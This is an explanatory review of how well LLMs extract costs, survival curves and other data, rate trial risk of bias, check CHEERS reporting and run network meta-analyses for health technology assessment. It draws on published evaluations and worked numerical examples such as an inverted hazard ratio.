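The F1 score on 19 papers was 0.95 for economic results in tables, 0.80 for those in the text and 0.93 for study details. The main errors were putting a cost in the wrong category and leaving results out.

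### Why costs are harder than other numbers

A sample size needs little explanation, but a cost means nothing without its context. Suppose a study of lung cancer care contains this table:

| Patients | Mean cost per month | Median cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| All | £1,200 | £700 |
| Before the cancer progresses | £800 | £500 |
| After the cancer progresses | £1,900 | £1,300 |

All six figures are plausible monthly costs. A Markov model with separate states for stable and worse disease needs the £800 and £1,900 figures. If a tool returns £1,200 for both states, it has copied a real number from the wrong group.

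A tool may also extract the median cost instead of the mean. A payer needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of patients gives the total bill. A few very expensive patients usually pull the mean well above the median. The lung cancer drug from the first section gives patients an extra year of life and has an ICER of £30,000. If care in that year costs a mean of £1,200 a month but the tool returns the median of £700, the drug's extra cost falls from £27,000 to £21,000 and its ICER to about £23,300, which is below NICE's standard range. Someone will probably notice if the tool confuses a monthly cost with a yearly one, because the figure changes twelvefold, but an error of £500 a month is much easier to overlook.

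Reviewers also need the currency and price year to convert old costs to current prices. When a paper didn't state the price year, *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations of Diagnostic Tests in Brazil* assumed it was the year of publication. If the prices were three years older and inflation was 4% a year, this assumption would make the converted cost about 11% too low. An LLM may make the same assumption without mentioning it, unless the field description tells it to leave a missing price year blank.

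### The same review by hand and with AI

In a study funded by the drug company Astellas, one team manually reviewed published studies on the costs and health-care use of people with metastatic pancreatic cancer. A separate team repeated the review with the AI features of Nested Knowledge, a commercial review platform. For data extraction, they used Smart Tags, a feature in which an LLM answers a branching set of questions about each PDF. A reviewer compared every answer with the table from the manual review, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

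On average, 73% of the values for each paper were correct, 13% were incorrect, 8% were missing and 5% were incomplete. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 88% across papers. It was highest for health-care use, such as hospital stays (84%), and lower for patient characteristics (67%), costs (66%) and study characteristics (63%).

The kind of error differed too. For patient characteristics, the tool omitted more values (18%) than it got wrong (9%). For costs, 25% of values were incorrect on average, and in one paper 56% were. The researchers suggest this is because papers report costs inconsistently, so extracting them takes interpretation. They found no invented content.

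The study's result for full-text screening was much worse, but the method was makeshift. Nested Knowledge had no feature for this task at the time, so the team used Smart Tags to look for passages on each of five criteria: the four PICO elements and the study design. The reviewers counted a paper as included if the tool found something for all five, and excluded otherwise. This procedure identified 17 of the 61 papers that the manual review had included.

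Requiring all five items makes the test very strict. If a tool found each item in 78% of eligible papers, and its misses were independent, it would find all five in only about 29% of them (0.78^5), close to the 28% observed (17 of 61). So the result shows that the extraction feature often missed one of the items, especially the study type and the disease stage. It is weak evidence about tools built for full-text screening. With prompts written for that purpose, two of the three models that Looareesuwan and colleagues tested found at least 83% of the eligible papers in every review.

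### Other tests on economic evidence

Nested Knowledge later replaced Smart Tags with newer versions. Phan and Lunan (2026), in *Performance of AI-Assisted Data Extraction Across Economic Systematic Literature Review Categories*, tested one of them on ten economic evaluations of treatments for a type of leukaemia. Of the cost data it extracted, 98% were correct. But it must have missed more than a fifth of the cost data, because its two highest recall figures were 92% for study characteristics and 79% for health-care use. The missing items included the ranges around the costs, which modellers need to test how uncertain their results are. The tool also found some items that the human reviewer had missed, including results of sensitivity analyses.

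The pancreatic cancer studies measured what real patients cost, while the leukaemia papers described economic models, which usually list their costs in a table of inputs. This difference may explain why the share of incorrect costs fell from 25% to 2%, so the fall can't be attributed to better software.

Lunn, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extraction in Literature Reviews Using an Artificial Intelligence Model*, show how much depends on the prompt. With their first prompts, GPT-4o had F1 scores between 0.37 and 0.52. After several rounds of revision, the best scores were still well below those of people:

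| Type of data | Papers | GPT-4o, best prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic evaluations | 7 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Costs and health-care use | 4 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Utilities | 4 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Even these scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers revised the prompts on the same papers they used for scoring. GPT-4o had trouble distinguishing costs from health-care use, finding the sources of a model's inputs and finding all the utilities in a paper.

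The LLM looks better when it is compared with an existing database compiled by people. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Large Language Models to Extract Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Data*, had a customised version of GPT-4o extract 36 variables from 34 cost-effectiveness papers. They then compared both its answers and the same papers' entries in the Tufts registry, a large database of such analyses, with data that researchers had checked. GPT-4o matched the checked data 88% of the time and the registry matched it 90% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both had about four of the 36 variables wrong in a typical paper.

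GPT-4o was better than the registry at describing patients and treatments. It did worst on the number and type of utilities, the number of incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs), and the "quadrant" of each ratio, which records whether the new treatment costs more or less than the old one and yields more or fewer QALYs. An ICER of £30,000 can mean paying £30,000 for each QALY gained or saving £30,000 for each QALY lost, so recording the wrong quadrant can reverse the conclusion.

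*Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports* (Versteeg, De Bruin and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3 Opus on 50 NICE reports covering 60 combinations of drug and disease. The model was right in 88% to 98% of cases for 12 of the 14 items it extracted, including NICE's final recommendation. It was less accurate for the comparator (72%) and for NICE's verdict on how well the drug worked compared with other treatments (73%). It often listed treatments that appear in the report but were not the comparators NICE considered most relevant. It also tended to record a positive verdict where NICE had found the evidence too uncertain.

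*Ready for Prime Time* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested a GPT agent on companies' submissions to HTA bodies. Experts rated all the agent's extractions of simple items as correct or partly correct. But they rated only 67% of its extractions of modelling assumptions, and 56% of those of the committee's criticisms, as good or excellent.

### AI-assisted extraction compared with people working alone

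In practice, a person usually checks what the LLM extracts. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison used a version of Claude and covered six real reviews of medical treatments, with 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

| | AI with human check | People only |
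|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted arm was at least as accurate as the other arm and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed items were the most common error in both arms. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better. The result may not apply to cost studies, where incorrect values seem to be more common.

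The two arms gave matching answers for only 77% of the items. Since each was wrong about a tenth of the time, they probably made mostly different mistakes, so comparing an AI extraction with a human one should reveal many of them. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) recommend that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and that a second person resolve the differences. In their test, Elicit and ChatGPT had precision and recall of about 90%.

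Randomised evidence is scarce. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found 222 studies of AI tools for reviews up to early 2025, of which 58 covered data extraction and only one was a randomised trial. A more recent crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026), reported 100% accuracy both with an LLM (9 of 9 items) and without one (11 of 11), but 9 out of 9 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about a third. Tasks took about eight minutes less with the LLM, but the difference was not statistically significant.

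Accuracy also varies widely between types of data. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), GPT-4o extracted 82% of background facts without error but only 64% of outcome results. In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Mishra, Vats and Wang (2026) reviewed seven recent studies and found accuracy as low as 37% for some data from regulatory documents and clinical trials. A tool's overall accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how well it will extract the few numbers that determine the ICER.

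### The right number in the wrong cell

A missing value leaves an empty cell, so the reviewer can see the gap and go back to the paper. A value from the wrong row is harder to notice because it looks reasonable and a search for it in the paper succeeds. To find the error, the reviewer has to read the row label, the column heading and often the footnotes, which takes nearly as long as extracting the number from scratch.

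Some omissions, though, leave no empty cell. If a paper reports five utilities and the tool returns three, the table has three rows. In the tests by Lunn and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, the tools were weak at finding all the utilities. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), which tested data extraction for meta-analyses, all the models had high precision but poor recall because they left out key information. Prompts customised for the task raised recall by up to 15%.

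Many tools return the source passage with each value, which is a good defence against fabrication because software can search the paper for the quoted words and flag any value whose quotation isn't there. Fabrication seems to be fairly rare when the model has the document. Versteeg and colleagues found none, while Helms Andersen and colleagues counted seven cases, or 4% of the extracted data. In *Accelerating Dynamic HTA Landscaping in Oncology* (2026), one of two agents invented content when processing a Spanish report.

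An entry can be wrong even when the quotation supporting it is genuine. In one example from Wang, Datta and colleagues' review, the model recorded that vaccination would prevent 652 cases of disease and 23 deaths in a group of Black Americans, and quoted the sentence containing those numbers. But it filed them under health-care resource use, although cases and deaths are health outcomes. The extracted value also leaves out the estimate's assumption, given in the same sentence, that one vaccine does not work against a common form of pneumonia. A reviewer who checked only that the numbers matched the quotation would miss both problems.

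A quotation is even less helpful with tables, because the row containing "£1,200" may be far from the heading that identifies it as a mean. It makes sense to ask the model for the row label, column heading, unit, period and patient group as separate fields, so a reviewer can check each one. Quotations also don't reveal results the model left out.

Running the extraction twice catches only some of these errors. When Versteeg and colleagues repeated theirs, 1.7% of the values changed in meaning, including four comparators and one final recommendation. But about 17 of the 60 comparators were wrong in the first run, so the model must have repeated most of those wrong answers.

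### Reading survival curves from figures

Phan and Lunan's tool also misread figures, which is a serious weakness because trial reports often present survival results mainly as a graph. A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the estimated share of patients still alive at each point, and steps down whenever someone dies. Companies rarely release individual patient data, so modellers reconstruct approximate data from the published curves of competing drugs and use them to compare treatments or estimate survival beyond the end of the trial.

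To do this, software finds the axes, converts each pixel on the curve to a time and a survival share, and works backwards through the Kaplan–Meier formula. If $n$ patients are at risk just before a step and the curve falls from $S_{\text{before}}$ to $S_{\text{after}}$, the number of deaths is

$$d = n\left(1 - \frac{S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

If 100 patients are at risk and the survival curve falls from 0.80 to 0.76, five of them have died. Many figures have a risk table underneath, which gives the number of patients still under observation at regular intervals. If the table gives 88 at the next interval and there were no other deaths, seven patients must have left the study alive.

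*KM-GPT* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. GPT-5 reads the labels and the risk table, and conventional image-processing software traces the curves. The system processed 538 of 540 artificial single-curve plots and read every axis and risk table in those 538 correctly. The typical area between the true and reconstructed curves was 1.8% of the plot, with a 95% interval reaching 8.8%.

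In a two-year trial, an error of 1.8% changes average survival by at most 0.4 months, or about 0.025 QALYs at a utility of 0.7. An error of 8.8% changes it by up to 2.1 months, or 0.12 QALYs. That is close to the 0.13 QALYs that would push the lung cancer drug above NICE's standard range.

The errors grew in the last quarter of the follow-up period, when few patients remain and the curve may run close to the axis. This part of the curve can strongly influence estimates of survival after the trial ends, so small errors may grow when the model extends the curve. People also find this part hard to reconstruct. In one arm of a breast cancer trial, the published median survival was 19.4 months. KM-GPT's reconstruction gave 19.5 months, but the curve in an earlier manual reconstruction never fell to 50%, so it had no median.

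These errors are easier to catch than errors in a cost table because a reconstruction can be checked against the numbers printed with the figure. *StochIKM* (Ke, Song and colleagues, 2026) accepts a reconstruction only if it matches the risk table exactly and agrees closely with the curve and with any printed median and number of deaths. A curve attached to the wrong treatment will usually not match that treatment's median. If no reconstruction meets the limits, the program loosens some of them in fixed steps and reports this. The preprint contains two conflicting sets of results, one for 97 trial arms and one for 79. In both, StochIKM reproduced every risk table, while an older algorithm reproduced fewer than half. StochIKM could not trace four arms in one figure, where pairs of curves shared a colour and differed only in line style.

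*KMGen* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that writes new image-processing code for each plot, draws the extracted curve over the original and corrects itself until the two line up. *A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles* (Debonneuil, 2026) instead describes a program that gives the figure to a cheap model with a single prompt, reads it twice and flags doubtful results. In a sample of published figures on the lifespans of mammals, 96 of 99 readings were correct, and the three failures were all among the 29 that the program flagged. But its check tests whether the extracted points lie on a line in the figure, so it cannot confirm that they lie on the right one when two curves run close together, and it cannot detect a missing curve.

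Debonneuil ran both methods on five artificial plots. KMGen had an average error of 0.5% of the plot and cost $2.88 per figure, while the single prompt had an average error of 2.5% and cost less than a cent. The cheaper single prompt makes sense for thousands of animal studies. A company's submission may depend on only a few survival curves, so the company should use the more accurate method and have someone compare each extracted curve with the original figure.

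## Judging study quality and pooling results

After extracting the data, reviewers judge how much they can trust each study and then pool the studies that are similar enough. LLMs can usually find what a paper reports about its methods. They often disagree with people about whether a weakness matters, but people also often disagree with each other. Pooling is more mechanical, and in tests an LLM has chosen and run standard statistical models correctly, but one wrong entry in the data can reverse the ranking of the treatments.

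### What reviewers look for in a trial

A trial is biased if a flaw in its design or conduct pushes the result in one direction. The usual tool for judging this risk is RoB 2, which Cochrane released in 2019 to replace an older version, RoB 1. It covers five domains. In a trial of the lung cancer drug, the problems might look like this:

| Domain | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | Doctors could guess the next assignment and steered healthier patients to the new drug |
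| Departures from the assigned treatment | Patients who learned they were on the older chemotherapy switched to something else |
| Missing outcomes | The sickest patients stopped returning their questionnaires |
| Measurement of the outcome | Doctors who knew the treatment decided whether the cancer had grown |
| Choice of reported result | The team measured several outcomes and published the most favourable |

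Each domain has three to seven "signalling questions", which reviewers answer with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. A flowchart turns the answers into a rating for the domain of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The trial then gets an overall rating, which is high risk if any domain is high risk.

### How an LLM applies RoB 2

The user uploads the trial report, and ideally its protocol, with a prompt that explains the tool. A 2026 review of nerve stimulation for long COVID, *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, published its prompt, which told Claude models to answer the signalling questions, rate each domain and cite specific text from the paper. Two of the review's authors also rated the studies before looking at the AI's ratings, so the AI could not influence their judgments.

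*ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool in which the LLM answers the signalling questions, a person checks the answers, and ordinary code applies the flowcharts. Using code removes the risk of an LLM misapplying a flowchart, but wrong answers can still produce wrong ratings.

### Agreement with human ratings

Simple agreement is a poor measure when most trials get the same rating. Suppose two reviewers each rate 80% of trials as low risk and 20% as high risk. Even if they did this at random, they would agree on 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

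$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agree on 75% of trials, their kappa is only 0.22.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses. A panel of three reviewers rated each trial's risk of bias without seeing the published ratings, and o3 rated the trials separately. For the overall rating, agreement with the panel was lower for o3 (kappa 0.23) than for the published ratings (0.36). The panel members agreed more with each other (0.56), but they were working together on the same project, so the agreement between two separate teams, 0.36, is a better benchmark for o3. The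 confidence intervals for 0.23 and 0.36 overlap widely, so o3 may have been no worse than a second team.

Agreement in other studies ranges from almost none to substantial. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) was an early test. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with ratings from leading medical journals. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) used trials from reviews in obstetrics and gynaecology. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) used a single Cochrane review on preventing mental illness.

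| Who rated the trials | Compared with | Trials | Kappa, overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Eisele-Metzger and colleagues) | Cochrane reviewers | 100 | 0.22 |
| o3, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 (Nyrhi and colleagues) | Published reviews | 100 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| o3 (Gandhi and colleagues) | Published reviews | 50 | 0.14 |
| o3 (Gandhi and colleagues) | New human panel | 50 | 0.23 |
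| GPT-5 (Nagao and Kawakita) | Published reviews | 180 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| GPT-5 (Liang and colleagues) | One Cochrane review | 97 | 0.78 |
| Authors of published reviews (Gandhi and colleagues) | New human panel | 50 | 0.36 |

The studies calculated kappa in slightly different ways, and some gave partial credit for near misses, so small differences between rows mean little. Nyrhi and colleagues cite kappas of 0.15 to 0.20 for trained human reviewers using RoB 2, which makes the results of the models they tested look less bad.

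In two studies, GPT-5 did better than older models on the same trials. Nagao and Kawakita found that GPT-5 matched the published overall rating for 60% to 62% of trials, GPT-4o for 45% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 43%. In Liang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.44 for o3-mini and 0.42 for GPT-3.5. The 0.78 is hard to interpret because all the human ratings came from one review team, which probably applied the tool more consistently than many separate teams would. The review also appeared in 2023, so its ratings may have been in GPT-5's training data. This training-data problem could affect any test based on published ratings, but not the comparison with Gandhi and colleagues' new panel.

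Pietrancosta and colleagues reported that GPT-5 Pro was 83% accurate at this task and outperformed humans. But they scored both against a reference that GPT and people had produced together, which may have favoured GPT.

### Finding a fact and judging what it means

To rate a study's risk of bias, a reviewer has to find out what happened, for example that 12% of patients dropped out, and then decide whether it could have changed the result. The dropouts matter little if patients moved house, but a lot if they left because the drug made them ill.

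Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the risk of bias in 29 trials twice and compared the results with Cochrane's ratings. Of the 290 domain ratings, 74 differed. In 19 of these, the model and the Cochrane reviewers had drawn on different information from the paper. In the other 55, the model had found the same key facts but reached a different conclusion. So a reviewer who only checks the model's quotations against the paper would miss most of the disagreements.

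Not all 74 were the model's mistakes. Cochrane's ratings of one trial appeared to contain a typing error that affected three domains.

Accuracy also depends on how much judgement a domain requires. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested small GPT-5 models on 100 trials with the older RoB 1 tool. They used software to write and refine a prompt for each domain from 30 labelled examples. The models matched the human rating for 80% of trials on random sequence generation, which papers often state in one sentence, but for only 30% on missing outcome data. In that domain, the models gave a low-risk rating to just 19% of the trials that people had rated low risk, so they often raised concerns where the reviewers saw none.

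Human reviewers also struggled with this domain. *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the newer tool, reports that reviewers using RoB 1 had particular difficulty with missing data and selective reporting. Some of the models' apparent errors there may be disagreements with doubtful human ratings.

Selective reporting is also hard to judge because the necessary evidence is usually outside the paper. To notice that a team dropped an outcome, a reviewer has to compare the paper with the protocol or the trial's entry in a public registry. Nyrhi and colleagues found that all four models failed to retrieve public protocols, even when the prompt told them to and they had correctly identified the registration number. In Nagao and Kawakita's test, agreement on this domain was only 47% to 51%. Uploading the protocol with the paper is an easy fix, but it may not improve the overall rating much. When Nyrhi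 and colleagues filled in the human rating for this domain wherever the protocol was missing, o3's overall kappa stayed near zero because the model was also too strict in other domains.

A correct rating can also come with a poor explanation. Liang and colleagues searched each trial report for the five passages most relevant to each of the model's answers, then had GPT-5 decide whether they supported the answer and its explanation. About 64% of GPT-5's answers had support. The share rose when more passages were provided, so some of the other answers probably had support elsewhere in the report. But the figure may be too high, because GPT-5 was judging its own answers. The model's settings also mattered. With GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, the share of supported answers fell by about ten percentage points and accuracy by about twelve.

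### What a wrong rating changes

In Gandhi and colleagues' test, o3 rated 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original review authors. Although o3 was stricter overall, it identified only 5 of the 11 trials that the panel rated as high risk, and it rated two of the six it missed as low risk. It also rated 12 trials as high risk that the panel did not.

Reviewers often repeat an analysis without the high-risk trials to see whether the result changes. If these 50 trials belonged to one review, reviewers would remove 11 using the panel's ratings and 17 using o3's, with only 5 in common. The two analyses could then give different results even if every number had been copied correctly. A company could also benefit from a rating that is too lenient for its own trial, or too strict for a competitor's.

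Small error rates in individual domains add up in the overall rating. If a model wrongly raises a concern in 10% of domains, and these errors are independent, it will raise at least one false concern in 41% of flawless trials rated on five domains (1 − 0.9⁵).

Kappa does not show whether a model rates risk too high or too low. Of the four models Nyrhi and colleagues tested, Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest RoB 2 kappa, but it found only 5% of the trials that the published reviews had rated high risk. o3 had the lowest kappa and found 55% of them, although only 38% of its high-risk ratings matched the reviews. o3 would have been more useful for deciding which trials a person should examine first.

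### Checking economic studies against CHEERS

The Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) are a checklist of what a published economic evaluation should report, such as the treatments compared, how the authors valued health outcomes and how they dealt with uncertainty. A paper can satisfy every item and still have a bad model. For example, it may report the assumption that a lung cancer drug's benefit lasts for life, but that assumption may be implausible.

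Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, tested GPT-4o on 110 papers and 26 checklist items. They turned each item into a yes-or-no question and ran it as a separate prompt. The model returned a verdict, an explanation and a quotation from the paper. Two people from a pool of eight scored every answer from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the verdict was correct but weakly supported, and a 4 meant it was correct and well supported.

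Agreement ranged from 78% with the harsher of the two reviewers to 95% with the more lenient, counting scores of 3 and 4 as agreement. The study reports a range of 72.3% to 94.7%, but its lower figure counts only scores of 4. The reviewers found no fabricated content.

These figures probably overstate GPT-4o's performance, because the reviewers marked its answers instead of first assessing the papers themselves. A confident explanation with a genuine quotation can persuade a reviewer who might otherwise have disagreed. The reviewers were also students and faculty in informatics, and the average kappa between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some items caused confusion because they combine several requirements, such as a study's setting, location and dates. Splitting these into separate questions would help both people and the model.

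GPT-4o was very good at judging whether a paper had reported its uncertainty analysis, which authors usually describe in standard terms. It was bad at judging whether a paper had reported effects on different social groups or the involvement of patients. By the harsher scores, it recognised only 10% to 12% of the papers that reported these things. It had the opposite problem with background and objectives, where it passed nearly every paper.

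GPT-4o gave the median paper an overall score of 17 out of 26, while the reviewers' corrections implied 18 to 21. It had not read the supplementary files, where authors may put details that don't fit in the paper, so a "no" from the model is best treated as a reason to check again. Finding a missing item takes a few minutes, but judging the quality of the economic model requires an expert, and this study did not test whether an LLM could do that.

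### Automating a network meta-analysis

A network meta-analysis needs a statistical model that suits the type of data, so counts of deaths, average blood pressures and hazard ratios each need a different one. The analyst writes and runs code for the model, then checks whether results from trials of the same comparison differ by more than chance (heterogeneity), whether direct and indirect comparisons conflict (inconsistency), and whether the simulation has settled on a stable answer (convergence). Then the analyst explains the results.

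In an early pilot, *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Network Meta-Analyses*, Reason, Benbow and colleagues (2024) tried GPT-4 on four case studies. In a later study, *The "Artificial Intelligence Statistician"*, Reason, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the statistical model, run the analysis, evaluate the output and interpret the results. They gave it an analysis-ready dataset and did not tell it which statistical model to use. They compared its results with the worked examples in a NICE technical guide and with other published analyses.

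The results closely matched the published ones. The small differences from NICE's examples were about as large as those from existing R code. A letter about the study, *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence Into Evidence Synthesis* (2026), reports that the process identified the correct statistical framework in all 16 NICE examples. For the last step, *Exploring the ability of generative AI to interpret and report comprehensive NMA* (2025), a conference abstract, similarly found that an LLM correctly assessed heterogeneity, inconsistency and convergence.

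This is good evidence that an LLM can do the routine statistics, but the test was easy in two respects. NICE's examples are public, along with their data, code and answers, so Claude may have seen them in training. The data were also ready for analysis, so someone had already decided which trials belonged in the network and how to enter their results. There is also a commercial interest, since a conference version of the work, *Utilizing Generative AI to Automate Model Selection and Network Meta-Analyses*, lists speakers from Estima Scientific, a consultancy, and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.

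Pietrancosta and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro repeat the pooling step of five reviews by their own group, starting from the original authors' data. The results were similar to the published ones but not always identical.

### A hazard ratio entered upside down

A hazard ratio compares how fast events such as deaths occur in two groups. If the hazard ratio for treatment B against treatment A is 0.70, patients on B die at a rate 30% lower than patients on A. Suppose A is the older chemotherapy, B is what English hospitals use now, and C is the company's new drug. One trial compared B with A and found a hazard ratio of 0.70. Another compared C with A and found 0.80. No trial compared C with B, so the analysis works it out on the logarithmic scale:

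$$\ln HR_{CB} = \ln HR_{CA} - \ln HR_{BA}$$

This is the same as dividing 0.80 by 0.70, which gives 1.14. Patients on the new drug die at a rate about 14% higher than patients on current care.

Suppose the paper on B reports its result the other way round, as 1.43 for A against B. An extraction tool copies the 1.43 but records it as the result for B against A.

| | Correct entry | First ratio upside down |
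|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| C against A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C against B | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Ranking, lowest death rate first | B, C, A | C, A, B |

The new drug now appears to cut the death rate by 44% compared with current care, and current care falls from first place to last. The code runs without complaint because 1.43 is a perfectly possible hazard ratio. The result doesn't look any less certain either. Turning a ratio upside down only changes the sign of its logarithm, so the standard error stays the same:

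$$SE_{CB} = \sqrt{SE_{CA}^2 + SE_{BA}^2}$$

Using the wrong ratio would greatly change the economic model's results. If patients on current care live two years on average and the death rate is constant over time, patients on the new drug would live an average of 21 months with the correct ratio (24 ÷ 1.14) and 43 months with the wrong one (24 ÷ 0.56). At a utility of 0.7, the difference is nearly 1.3 QALYs per patient, about ten times the 0.13 QALYs that would push the lung cancer drug above NICE's standard range.

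The usual diagnostics won't catch this. With one trial per comparison, there is no heterogeneity to measure, and the simulation converges normally. An inconsistency check works only if another trial has compared B with C directly. An LLM asked to interpret the output could also miss the error and fluently describe the new drug's advantage. The best check is to go back to the paper and see which group lived longer. Code can do part of this by flagging any trial where the hazard ratio favours one treatment and the median survival favours the other.

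### Are the trials similar enough?

The same reversal can happen even when every number is correct. An indirect comparison assumes that B would have done about as well against A in the patients in C's trial. Suppose B's trial enrolled patients who had never had treatment, while C's trial enrolled patients whose first treatment had failed. If B's hazard ratio in that second group would have been 0.85 instead of 0.70, the fair comparison of C with B is 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or 0.94, which makes the new drug (C) slightly better than current care (B) instead of worse.

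An LLM can help by listing the patients' ages, disease stages and earlier treatments side by side, and by pointing out that patients on chemotherapy lived much longer in one trial than in the other. But someone still has to judge whether a difference changes how well the drugs work, which depends on clinical knowledge and often on evidence that doesn't exist. These judgments have no answer key, so a test like the one with NICE's 16 examples can't measure how good an LLM is at making them.

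### Fixed or random effects

When several trials have made the same comparison, the analyst also has to decide how to average them. A fixed-effect model assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies between trials, with variance τ². The weight of a trial with standard error *s* is

$$w_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{s^2} \qquad w_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{s^2 + \tau^2}$$

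Adding τ² makes the weights more equal, so small trials count for more. Suppose two trials compare B with A. The large one has a hazard ratio of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.08 on the log scale, and the small one has a hazard ratio of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.20. A common method estimates τ² at about 0.12.

| | Weight of the small trial | Pooled hazard ratio (95% interval) | C against B |
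|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | 14% | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) | 1.01 |
| Random effects | 44% | 0.67 (0.40 to 1.13) | 1.19 |

The new drug looks as good as current care with fixed effects, but worse with random effects, though that result is much less certain. The two trials disagree by more than chance would easily explain, which favours random effects. But two trials are far too few to estimate the between-trial variance (τ²) well, and the small trial may differ for a reason that calls for excluding it.

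An LLM can read software output showing whether a fixed-effects or random-effects model fits the data better. But when each comparison has only one trial, the data contain no information about the between-study variance, τ², so both models fit about equally well. An LLM that defaults to the simpler model will then choose fixed effects and may report intervals that are too narrow. Once the code exists, running both models takes almost no extra work. Running twenty versions and submitting the most favourable is just as easy, so the company should choose its main analysis in the protocol, before anyone has seen the results.

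## Choosing the structure and inputs of an economic model

Pooling the trials shows how well the lung cancer drug works compared with current care. To turn that into an ICER, the company needs an economic model, and analysts make most of the important modelling decisions before anyone writes code. LLMs can suggest a sensible structure and find many of the inputs. But these choices rarely have a single right answer, and many tests only check whether an LLM's choices match those in a published model.

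### Decisions before the code

| Decision | For the lung cancer drug | What an analyst might ask an LLM to do |
|---|---|---|
| Health states | Stable disease, worse disease, death | Describe the course of the disease and propose states |
| Comparator | The treatment English hospitals use now | List current treatments from guidelines and earlier appraisals |
| Time horizon | Until nearly all patients have died | Suggest a number of years and justify it |
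| Survival after the trial | A curve fitted to two years of data | Choose between several fitted curves |
| Probabilities, costs and utilities | Trial results, NHS prices, questionnaire answers | Find published values and give their sources |

Some of these choices affect each other. *Cost-effectiveness of tremelimumab plus durvalumab versus sorafenib for unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer drugs in China, used a partitioned survival model with three states. Overall survival (OS) is the share of patients still alive at time *t*, and progression-free survival (PFS) is the share alive whose cancer has not worsened. These two curves determine the share of patients in each state.

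$$\text{stable} = PFS(t) \qquad \text{worse} = OS(t) - PFS(t) \qquad \text{dead} = 1 - OS(t)$$

The analysts chose a 10-year horizon, which they expected to capture most of the important outcomes without relying too much on uncertain predictions. They also tested a 15-year horizon.

Choosing the comparator takes local knowledge. An LLM can list every treatment in a guideline, but the company needs the one that its drug would replace. The comparator was also one of the weakest items in Versteeg and colleagues' extraction test.

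### Proposing health states

In an early oncology study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Conceptualizing Health Economic Models*, an LLM described the course of a cancer and suggested a Markov model with four health states. The researchers thought its first description was close to what experts might have produced, though they still refined it.

*Exploring LLMs in the Conceptual and Functional Construction of Health Economic Models* (Veljanoska and Szende) compared ChatGPT-4's proposals with a published economic model of tests for Alzheimer's disease. ChatGPT-4's first structure matched the published one, in which patients can get worse but never better. It later added a step based on amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's, then dropped the step, partly because there was little data. That may be a reasonable simplification, but someone who saw only the final structure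 would not know it had been made.

People often choose structures informally too. *Economic Modeling Approaches in Recent NICE HTAs* examined the 69 appraisals that NICE published between January and June 2026, of which 44 included an economic model. Precedent and available data typically determined the structure. Two models were accepted only after being rebuilt to fix structural problems. An LLM trained on published research is probably biased towards precedent as well, so its proposals will tend to look familiar to reviewers whether or not they suit the drug.

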